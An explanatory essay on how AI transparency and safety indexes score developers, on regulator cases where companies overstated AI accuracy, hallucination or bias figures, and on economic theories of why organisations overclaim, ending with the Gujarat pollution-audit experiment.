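The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose AI models on how much they disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities first published it in 2023. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used for training, names the outsiders who tested the model's risks, or has a public policy on protecting whistleblowers.

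The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported "a significant decline from last year". However, the 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes between the editions.

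| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 altered, 55 new |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | The index team | The companies | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), states that the researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose the point.

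The choice of companies mattered even more. Five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The scores of the nine companies in both editions allow a fairer comparison.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | 17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55 | 49 | 6 |
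| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56 | 54 | 2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change in companies. The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Even the two-point fall is hard to interpret, because most of the questions were different. Some companies' scores also changed much more, in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. The other five fell, including Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31.

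Wan and colleagues acknowledge that several things contributed to the fall in the average, and they publish the comparison of the same nine companies. They also report that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts, which is better evidence of a decline than the 17-point fall because it does not depend on the scoring. In 2024, OpenAI named the firm that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped publishing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model that listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted, but released none for Llama 4.

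The rise from 37 to 58 also had mixed causes. The questions stayed the same, but in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports, and each made new information public for about 17 indicators on average. Some of the improvement was real, because outsiders learned things they hadn't known. But some of the new answers only clarified existing practice, as when companies stated that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

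The score also partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index. After the team sent out its first scores in 2025, companies could respond with corrections and new information, and the average rose by almost 10 points. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. This may be because less open companies refuse to write reports. There is some evidence for this, since the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six indicators that anyone could check from public material, with 4.6 points against 3.5. But that gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so effort probably matters as well.

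Within one edition, the scoring is fairly reliable. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. They would have agreed perhaps 57% of the time by chance, so their agreement is about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike ESG agencies, they followed the same written rules, which helped.

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the history of the index. A high score shows that a company is transparent, but not that its models are safe. A developer that fully described careless testing could earn most of the disclosure points, though readers would learn about the testing.

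### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to rate safety directly. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts read the evidence and grade companies from A+ to F in the areas they know about. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

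The AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from its December 2025 edition and added two, on military use and major safety incidents, so its trends are easier to trust than those of the Transparency Index. The table compares the two indexes for the seven companies that appeared in both in December 2025, when the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) came out. In the Safety Index, an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

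| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The correlation between the two December scores is about 0.75, slightly higher than for any pair of ESG agencies. With only seven companies, this could easily be luck. The correlation comes largely from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other four, xAI had the best safety score and by far the worst transparency score. The two sets of researchers also read many of the same company documents, so their scores aren't fully independent. IBM, which scored highest for transparency, isn't in the Safety Index.

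The Safety Index is more reliable for broad groupings than for small differences. OpenAI's grade went from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five experts grade each area and one of them marks OpenAI down by one step in one area, such as from B to B−, its overall score falls by 0.01. Three such changes would be enough to lower the grade. The institute's text still gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, while its table gives a C.

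Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh were less dramatic than they look, because in December less than 0.2 points separated fourth place from eighth. But xAI's score also fell by almost half, which is probably not just noise.

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how far they agree. It also lets each expert decide which indicators matter most within an area. Judging by the ESG research, these differences in weighting may be less of a problem than differences in how the experts read the evidence, some of which appear in their comments. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published no whistleblowing policy. Some experts found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. The experts explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although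 other companies had also sought defence work.

The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A careful company could reject the prohibition and might get a lower grade for information sharing as a result.

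The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. A company that publishes selectively could therefore get a better grade than it deserves. Its index is less vulnerable to this on current harms, because the experts also see benchmark results, lawsuits and news reports. They gave xAI an F in that area, citing the Grok image scandal.

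### A tonne of carbon and a harm from AI

ESG ratings are a useful warning for AI, but parts of ESG have an agreed physical unit, which responsible AI lacks. Two raters who disagree about a factory's emissions can calculate the tonnes of carbon dioxide from its fuel bills. Nobody can add up AI harms such as a wrongful rejection, a leaked medical record and a dangerous answer from a chatbot without deciding how much each one matters.

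Even figures in the same unit can differ depending on the accounting method. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused emissions of 1,999 tonnes under one method and zero under another. The higher figure reflects the power grids where the training took place, and the lower one credits Meta for the clean energy it buys. A reader can look up both methods and see why the figures differ, but there is no equivalent calculation to check when one rater gives a company a C for governance and another gives it 60 out of 100.

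Some kinds of AI harm can be measured as rates, such as wrongful rejections per thousand applicants or harmful answers per million requests. Raters could publish these rates separately and let readers decide how much weight to give each one. They would still have to agree on what counts as a wrongful rejection, but that is a narrower question than how to define "responsibility" as a whole.

Credit raters can agree closely because default has a fairly clear definition and companies have had about a century to develop common standards for financial reporting. AI raters have neither advantage, so experience alone may not make their scores converge.

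### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The European Union began to regulate ESG raters on 2 July 2026. The aim is to make ratings more transparent, comparable and reliable, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the raters directly. Those operating in the EU must notify ESMA and then apply for authorisation, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. The law firm Linklaters gives the deadlines for all but small raters as 2 August for the notice and 2 November for the application.

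The regulation covers how raters organise themselves, the methods they use and what they disclose. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes two sets of rules published in July. One lists what a rater must disclose to the public, its customers and the companies it rates. The other requires raters to keep their ratings separate from their other business, which should make it harder for a firm to give a generous score to a company that also buys its consulting services.

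The regulation doesn't impose a common method or require different raters to reach similar scores. Rater A and Rater B could both comply while giving the same company 70 and 37.5. But if they explain their methods properly, an investor can see that only Rater B covers lobbying and that it counts for half the score. This disclosure would help with differences in scope and weight, which caused 44% of the disagreement in the 2014 ratings. It would help less with differences in measurement unless the raters also published the data behind each category. The rules apply to the raters and not to the companies they rate, so a company can still publish only its favourable figures.

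The EU wrote this law for ESG ratings, and it sets no standard for scoring AI safety. The AI indexes already publish more about their methods than many ESG agencies have. The Transparency Index releases its indicators and the companies' reports, and the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence its experts read. The institute could also publish each expert's grades anonymously. Readers could then see whether the gap between two companies' grades is larger than the usual gap between two experts' grades for the same company.

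## Published claims contradicted by regulators or internal documents

The Future of Life Institute has to assume that what AI companies tell it is true. But regulators can demand the evidence behind a claim, and leaks sometimes let outsiders compare a public figure with internal ones. Regulators and leaks have both exposed apparent overclaiming, which is stating more than the evidence supports.

### Pieces: severe errors in hospital summaries

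Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. Such software sometimes writes false statements, known as hallucinations. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the case (2024).

A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) had put the rate at less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, after its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. The ceiling it claimed later was 100 times lower. Better software or a narrower definition of "severe" could explain some of the difference.

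Pieces sorted hallucinations by severity, using a classification it had developed itself over several years. Its advertised rate left out every error it considered less than severe. If reviewers checked 100,000 summaries and found false statements in 1,500 of them, only one bad enough to count as severe, the severe rate would be 1 per 100,000, but 1.5% of summaries would contain a false statement. A doctor needs both rates to decide how carefully to read each summary.

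Establishing such a low rate also takes a lot of checking. By the rule of thumb applied to Microsoft's image tests, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show that the rate was below 1 per 100,000. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of work. Pieces had enough summaries to check, having produced more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But an error that nobody notices counts as a correct summary, which lowers the measured rate. In the 2023 press release, a hospital executive supported the software by citing the low share of summaries that clinicians edited. Like the acceptance rate for Microsoft's radiology drafts, that share doesn't measure accuracy.

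The Attorney General's investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were using the software. The office didn't announce an error rate of its own, so its finding is weaker evidence than a test result.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately. In a reply printed in full in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it argued that the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair defence of building its own system, but also a good reason to explain the system wherever the figure appears, because readers could not look up what "severe" meant.

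The legal result was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to follow the law, which lasts five years and carries no fine. Pieces must define any metric it advertises and disclose the method of calculation, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. It must also tell customers about known risks and limitations. Regulators also have reasons to overstate their results in press releases. The company complained that the Attorney General had overstated this agreement, which it said didn't mention the safety of its products at all.

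### IntelliVision: "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company, makes face recognition software for home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024 its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces". It also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, described how the company arrived at these claims in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.*, a complaint announced in December 2024. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images. The variants increased the number of images, but the software still learned from only about 100,000 people. The FTC also alleged that the company had no testing to support its claim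 about bias.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, measures the accuracy of face recognition software and publishes the results. IntelliVision had submitted its software in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST found that its error rates differed by sex and region of birth. On one common error, failing to recognise two pictures as the same person, IntelliVision was not among the 100 best in December 2023. That ranking contradicts the company's claim to "one of the highest accuracy rates", although software outside the top 100 isn't necessarily bad, because NIST tests a great many products.

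IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. No court tested them, and the FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The NIST results are public, though, so readers can check that part of the case without relying on the FTC.

The commissioners approved the complaint by 5 votes to 0. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that unequal error rates are only one possible definition of bias. Other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference. Ferguson didn't choose between them, but argued that because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it, the company needed evidence for every reasonable meaning a customer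 might give it. One such meaning was unequal error rates, which the software had.

The dispute over COMPAS showed that a tool can be unable to meet two reasonable standards of fairness at once. On Ferguson's reasoning, the maker of such a tool could never support an undefined advertising claim of "no bias", however much testing it did, but it could support a specific claim such as "equal false positive rates for men and women in this test".

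Under the final order, IntelliVision may not misrepresent how accurate its software is or how it performs across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The FTC also barred it from making any claim about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. Each breach could cost up to $51,744. The testing requirement matters most for responsible AI figures, because a company can break the law with a claim that happens to be true. Even if the software had turned out to be unbiased, IntelliVision would still have had no evidence of this when it made the claim.

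### Workado: 98% and 53%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of text. The company advertised 98% accuracy and, according to the Federal Register (2025), claimed this for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Workado didn't build or train the underlying model. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained only on abstracts of scholarly articles, although Workado advertised that the training also included blogs and Wikipedia. The 98% accuracy figure may well have been right for abstracts, but according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado hadn't tested whether the tool was equally accurate on the marketing copy and other ordinary writing that its customers usually submitted.

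When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it reported that independent testing had found the AI-detection tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate if half the texts came from AI. Truth in Advertising gives the figure as 53.2% but describes it as the share of AI-written text that the tool identified, which is a different measure. On an even mix, a tool that caught 53.2% of AI texts and never flagged human-written text would be right about 77% of the time. The FTC's description of the figure as overall accuracy is the safer one to use.

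If the tool really was 98% accurate on scholarly text and 53% on everything else, a customer whose documents were one-tenth scholarly could expect:

(0.1 × 98%) + (0.9 × 53%) = 57.5%

This error is a selection effect. Workado advertised a rate for one kind of text to people who used another kind, much as a company might quote a bias audit built on other employers' data.

Workado settled the complaint, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. CyberScoop reports that the company also had to retract its claims and notify customers, so those who had relied on the 98% figure would learn that it was in doubt.

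### Facebook: 97% found by software, perhaps 4% removed

Facebook's figure was more subtle, because it was probably accurate. In the first three months of 2021, its software detected 96.7% of the hate speech that the company acted on, up from 38% in 2018, according to Daily Maverick. The figure later passed 97%. Facebook called it the proactive detection rate:

proactive rate = posts its software found before any user reported them / all posts removed

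The denominator contains only hate speech that Facebook removed. Posts that neither the software nor the moderators caught don't appear anywhere in the calculation.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. One document, quoted in Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content*, estimated that the company might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and 0.6% of violence and incitement. An employee wrote that getting beyond 10% to 20% would be very difficult without a major change in strategy.

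Both figures can be true at once. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 4,000 of them. Its software found 3,880 of the 4,000 first, and users reported the other 120. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows show how the proactive rate responds to changes.

| Situation | Found by software | Reported by users | Total removed | Proactive rate | Share of all hate speech removed |
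|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,880 | 120 | 4,000 | 97% | 4% |
| Users give up and report half as much | 3,880 | 60 | 3,940 | 98% | 3.9% |
| Moderators act on 4,000 more user reports | 3,880 | 4,120 | 8,000 | 49% | 8% |

In the last row, Facebook removes twice as much hate speech and its proactive rate halves. The rate reasonably measures how much Facebook depends on its users to find the posts it removes, but it is almost useless for measuring how much hate speech is left.

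Journalists have misread Facebook's figures as removal rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress that the company "removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds". The actual claim was that software finds 94% of the hate speech the company removes. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI removed more than 97% of hateful or dangerous content. Members of Congress could probably make the same mistake.

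Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Facebook's internal figure of 3% to 5% as the share of hate speech *views* that came from posts the automated systems removed. If those systems mostly deleted posts that few people had seen, Facebook could have been removing more than 5% of hateful posts. The figure was also a research team's estimate, since nobody can count every hateful post on Facebook.

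Facebook (2021) replied that critics had misconstrued the proactive rate, and that it shows only how good the software is at finding content before people report it. The company sets a high threshold for automatic removal, because a lower one would delete more posts by people describing or condemning the abuse they had suffered. It argued that a better measure was prevalence, the share of views that contain hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to less than 1%. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that Zuckerberg suggested Haugen's documents were cherry-picked.

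Facebook was right about prevalence, which is much closer to an outcome measure. It counts what people saw, so it improves if a platform shows a hateful post to fewer people without deleting it. But someone has to label a sample of views to estimate it, so the estimate will be poor in languages with few trained reviewers. It also falls if people watch more cookery videos, even when they see as much hate speech as before. Because it is an average, it can be tiny for the whole platform and high for the group that the posts attack. At a prevalence of, say, 5 views in 10,000, a platform with 100 billion views a day would still show hate speech 50 million times a day.

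Alex Rochefort and Zak Rogoff of Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies' policies, concluded that Facebook had "repeatedly misled or lied to the public". They were judging the company's conduct across many subjects. For the proactive rate alone, "misled" is defensible but "lied" is not, because the figure came with a definition. Unlike the other cases, this one has no legal result. Haugen's complaints to the SEC are allegations, and the SEC isn't known to have made any finding about the figure.

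### Delve and the FTC's open inquiries

In March 2026 anonymous writers calling themselves DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of supplying unsound compliance reports. Their post, in *Delve*, drew on leaked files, but the accusation is not yet established. The American Bazaar quotes the writers as saying they were disappointed with the service, so they had a grievance against the company.

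IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) discussed what the claims against Delve would mean if they were accurate, and Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, still called them allegations two months later, so they don't belong beside the three settlements. IANS's point that companies relying on a flawed certificate may bear the legal risk themselves holds whether or not Delve did anything wrong. A customer who counts a supplier's certificates should therefore find out who did the testing.

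The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI are also open. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that companies hadn't previously disclosed. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed that it covered both companies and others. On 14 October the agency sent them civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands, and CBS News also covered them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

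The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency reportedly wants marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. With both, FTC staff could compare what the companies told customers with what their own files show, as Haugen's documents made possible for Facebook. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has announced no finding against either company, and a demand for documents isn't evidence that a published figure is wrong.

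### How common overclaiming is

The settled cases and the Facebook documents show how a company can arrive at a misleading figure, but not how often this happens, because they include only claims that were detected. For example, if 1,000 companies advertise figures about their AI, there will be three cases whether 300 overclaim and regulators catch 1% of them, or 30 overclaim and regulators catch 10%.

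The chance of detection probably varies a lot with the kind of claim. Workado's 98% was precise enough for someone to test, and NIST had already tested IntelliVision's software, but nobody outside Microsoft could test "strong baseline performance". Published cases therefore over-represent exact claims, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that vague wording is safer. Ferguson's argument is a reason to avoid vague wording, since it makes a company answerable for every reasonable reading.

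Consumer protection agencies also look mainly at claims used to sell something. The NHS figure of 43 minutes a day had weak support, but they are unlikely to pursue a government over an announcement about its own trial. New York City waited for complaints about hiring tools and received few. The public learned of Facebook's internal estimate only because an employee copied the documents, which most employees never do.

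A regulator could estimate how many advertised AI accuracy figures lack adequate testing by picking 200 figures at random and asking the companies for their evidence. If 60 had no adequate test, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The FTC's current inquiries won't produce such an estimate, because the agency chose the companies it is examining after a run of safety incidents.

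## Why organisations overstate: economic theory and a field experiment

Some companies lie, but an organisation can also publish misleading figures without anyone lying. Four ideas from economics and sociology help to explain why companies overclaim, and each predicts a different pattern in what they publish.

| Idea | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Organisations reward the work they can measure | Counts of work rise while unmeasured work suffers |
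| Readers treat silence as bad news | Companies publish everything, good or bad |
| Companies fear exposure | Some publish more, and others stop publishing |
| Procedures become detached from results | Programmes grow while harm stays the same |

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A bonus for a measurable task makes people work harder at it but draws effort away from their other tasks.

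Suppose a reviewer of AI systems will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Completing a review form takes an hour, and the manager can count the forms. The reviewer also spends time looking for faults that the form doesn't cover, which the manager can't measure. Forms are worth little if nobody looks for unexpected faults, so suppose that:

value of the work = hours on forms × hours looking for other faults

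| Pay | Hours on forms | Hours looking for other faults | Reviews reported | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus a bonus per form | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The bonus makes the reviewer work ten hours longer and raises the published figure two and a half times, but it makes the work worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best contract is a fixed wage. The example is extreme, because most reviewers care about their work and would keep looking for some faults, but it shows how Goodhart's law can apply even when the figure is accurate.

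The damage is smaller if the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. If reviewers learn where to look for other faults by filling in the form, rewarding completed forms may be sensible. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, found similar pressures inside companies. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023, most of them scientists and engineers. Ten described responsible AI as secondary to the product's usefulness and financial success. Seven wanted better ways to measure fairness, and seven said people saw responsible AI as grunt work. An employee of a large financial company doubted that any company would care much about it "until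 it starts hurting their wallets". Managers who can measure sales and launch dates but not fairness will probably direct effort to sales and launches.

These interviews are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers found people partly through their own contacts and interviewed them before most current AI rules came into force. The interviews are better evidence of how the pressure works, since the interviewees had seen or shaped the decisions themselves.

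### Why silence should be bad news

Economic theory also gives a reason to expect candour. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that sellers who can prove their quality for free should disclose it, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who doesn't.

Suppose five retailers have wrongful rejection rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per thousand applicants. If they all keep quiet, applicants will assume that each has the average rate of 30. The retailers with rates of 10 and 20 therefore gain by publishing. Applicants now assume that the three silent retailers average 40, so the one with a rate of 30 publishes too. The last two average 45, so the retailer with a rate of 40 also publishes. Applicants can then work out that the remaining retailer has a rate of 50.

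Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, describe two conditions under which this argument can fail, and both often hold for AI. The first is that disclosure is expensive or risky for the organisation. An employer that posts a low impact ratio, for example, risks a discrimination case. An interviewee in Wang and colleagues' study said that even a weak lawsuit could bring out embarrassing documents.

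The second is that outsiders don't know whether a company has the information. A retailer that has never measured its wrongful rejections has nothing to publish, and applicants can't distinguish it from one that measured them and withheld a bad result.

The argument also assumes that buyers can check a figure and agree on what a good one looks like. Hospitals couldn't look up what Pieces Technologies meant by a "severe" hallucination. One interviewee, describing how companies compete to look responsible, said that "no one agrees on what's enough". Buyers must also notice when a figure is missing, but most job applicants have probably never thought about wrongful rejection rates.

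### When the threat of exposure reduces disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as selective disclosure of a company's environmental or social record. They quote campaigners who criticised the cruise line Royal Caribbean for promoting its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the equipment on only three of its 26 ships.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, campaigners who expose such claims only sometimes make companies more open. A company has two projects, and each turns out well or badly. Its manager may or may not learn the results before reporting, and can withhold a result but can't lie about it. Campaigners investigate any company that reports only good news, and they punish it if they find that it hid a bad result.

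In an invented example, a good result is worth $1 million and a bad one nothing. The manager has a 50% chance of learning each result in time. Campaigners have a 25% chance of catching a company that hides a bad result, and their campaign costs it $2 million, so the expected penalty is $0.5 million. The table covers a company that knows one project went well and the other badly. Each column shows what investors would think the two projects were worth if they expected companies in this position to make that column's choice.

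| Company | Report only the good result | The same, minus the expected penalty | Report both | Report nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of its projects go well | $1.82m | $1.32m | $1m | $1.55m |
| 30% of its projects go well | $1.18m | $0.68m | $1m | $0.44m |

Without campaigners, both companies would report only the good result. With them, the company with the poor reputation reports both results, but the company with the good reputation reports nothing. Investors assume its silence probably means it hasn't learned its results yet, and they expect those results to be good.

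A respected AI developer might therefore respond to criticism by publishing less. One interviewee's company did responsible AI work but kept quiet about it for fear of bad publicity. All 16 interviewees mentioned bad press as a reason for companies to take responsible AI seriously, so the same fear can lead a company to do the work and to keep quiet about it.

A company gains less by staying silent when outsiders know that it measures its results. If the manager of the more successful company had a 95% chance of knowing each result, reporting nothing would be worth about $0.96 million, slightly less than reporting both results. In the model, managers have no reason to set up a system that gives them this knowledge, because it removes their excuse for silence. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may need to push companies to set one up. In AI, the equivalent would be a legal duty to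 keep a full register of systems and a log of incidents.

Real companies also have several audiences. *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of a later study of corporate disclosure, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulators' approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Lyon's explanation is that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Many AI developers are growing quickly and need permission to build data centres, so they may be tempted to do the same.

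### How customers react to exaggerated claims

How much exposure harms a company depends partly on how customers react. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested this with 401 Americans, who imagined buying cover from a fictitious health insurer. The insurer claimed either that it used AI or that it didn't. Participants then read that they had fallen ill and that the insurer had paid less than they expected. They also read whether it had used AI to calculate the amount. They rated the company from 1 to 7, with 7 the most favourable.

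| What the insurer claimed | It used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| That it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| That it did not use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that customers punish companies for hiding their use of AI but not for exaggerating it. They compare companies that made the same claim, truthfully or falsely. An insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored 2.44, almost the same as one that truthfully claimed to. An insurer that falsely denied using AI scored 2.12, far below the 3.39 for one that denied it truthfully.

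But a company deciding what to claim can't change what it has already done, so it should compare scores for the same behaviour. Among insurers that didn't use AI, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 0.95 lower than the one that told the truth. Among those that did use AI, the one that denied it scored only 0.37 lower. On this reading, falsely claiming to use AI lowered scores more than falsely denying it. Some of the 0.95 may reflect a dislike of insurers that advertise AI, whether or not they use it.

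The experiment concerns claims about using AI, and customers might react differently to false claims about safety or fairness. Participants also always learned the truth, whereas a company that expects to be caught one time in a hundred would give little weight to even a large loss of goodwill.

### Procedures detached from results

Sociologists have a different explanation, in which companies need not be hiding anything. Organisations adopt policies partly because customers, regulators and investors expect them, and the policies can then fail to achieve their goals. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell describe two ways this happens. Staff may ignore the policy, or they may follow it faithfully even though it does little to further its goal.

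The second is harder to spot, because the organisation passes every internal check. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that auditing encourages this, because auditors tend to examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. Organisations then put their effort into being easy to audit.

At one company in Wang and colleagues' interviews, responsible AI staff persuaded product teams to delay launches for a fixed number of weeks and demonstrate effort on responsible AI during that time. This was a sensible compromise, and teams accepted it because they knew when the delay would end. But a count of such delays would measure only the teams' effort, which doesn't help users unless it works.

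Empty procedures can become real, though. Two interviewees thought that public gestures sometimes led to substantive action, and another company tried to live up to an ethics award it had won. A new responsible AI policy with no results yet may therefore be the start of a useful programme, but this becomes less likely after several years without results.

### The Gujarat experiment

These theories are hard to test because researchers can rarely change an organisation's incentives and then check its figures independently. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did both in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

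Since 1996, Gujarat's courts have required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

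The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

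Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system. The table shows the approximate share of readings that met the legal limit.

| Audit system | Met the limit, according to the auditor | Met the limit, according to the engineers | Falsely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5% |

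The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the problem was mainly the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

The auditors' pass rate was 18 points lower for factories under the new system, although the engineers' readings suggest these factories were, if anything, slightly cleaner. Anyone who saw only the pass rates would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

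About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at these factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's behaviour. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and a compliance rate would not have shown most of their improvement.

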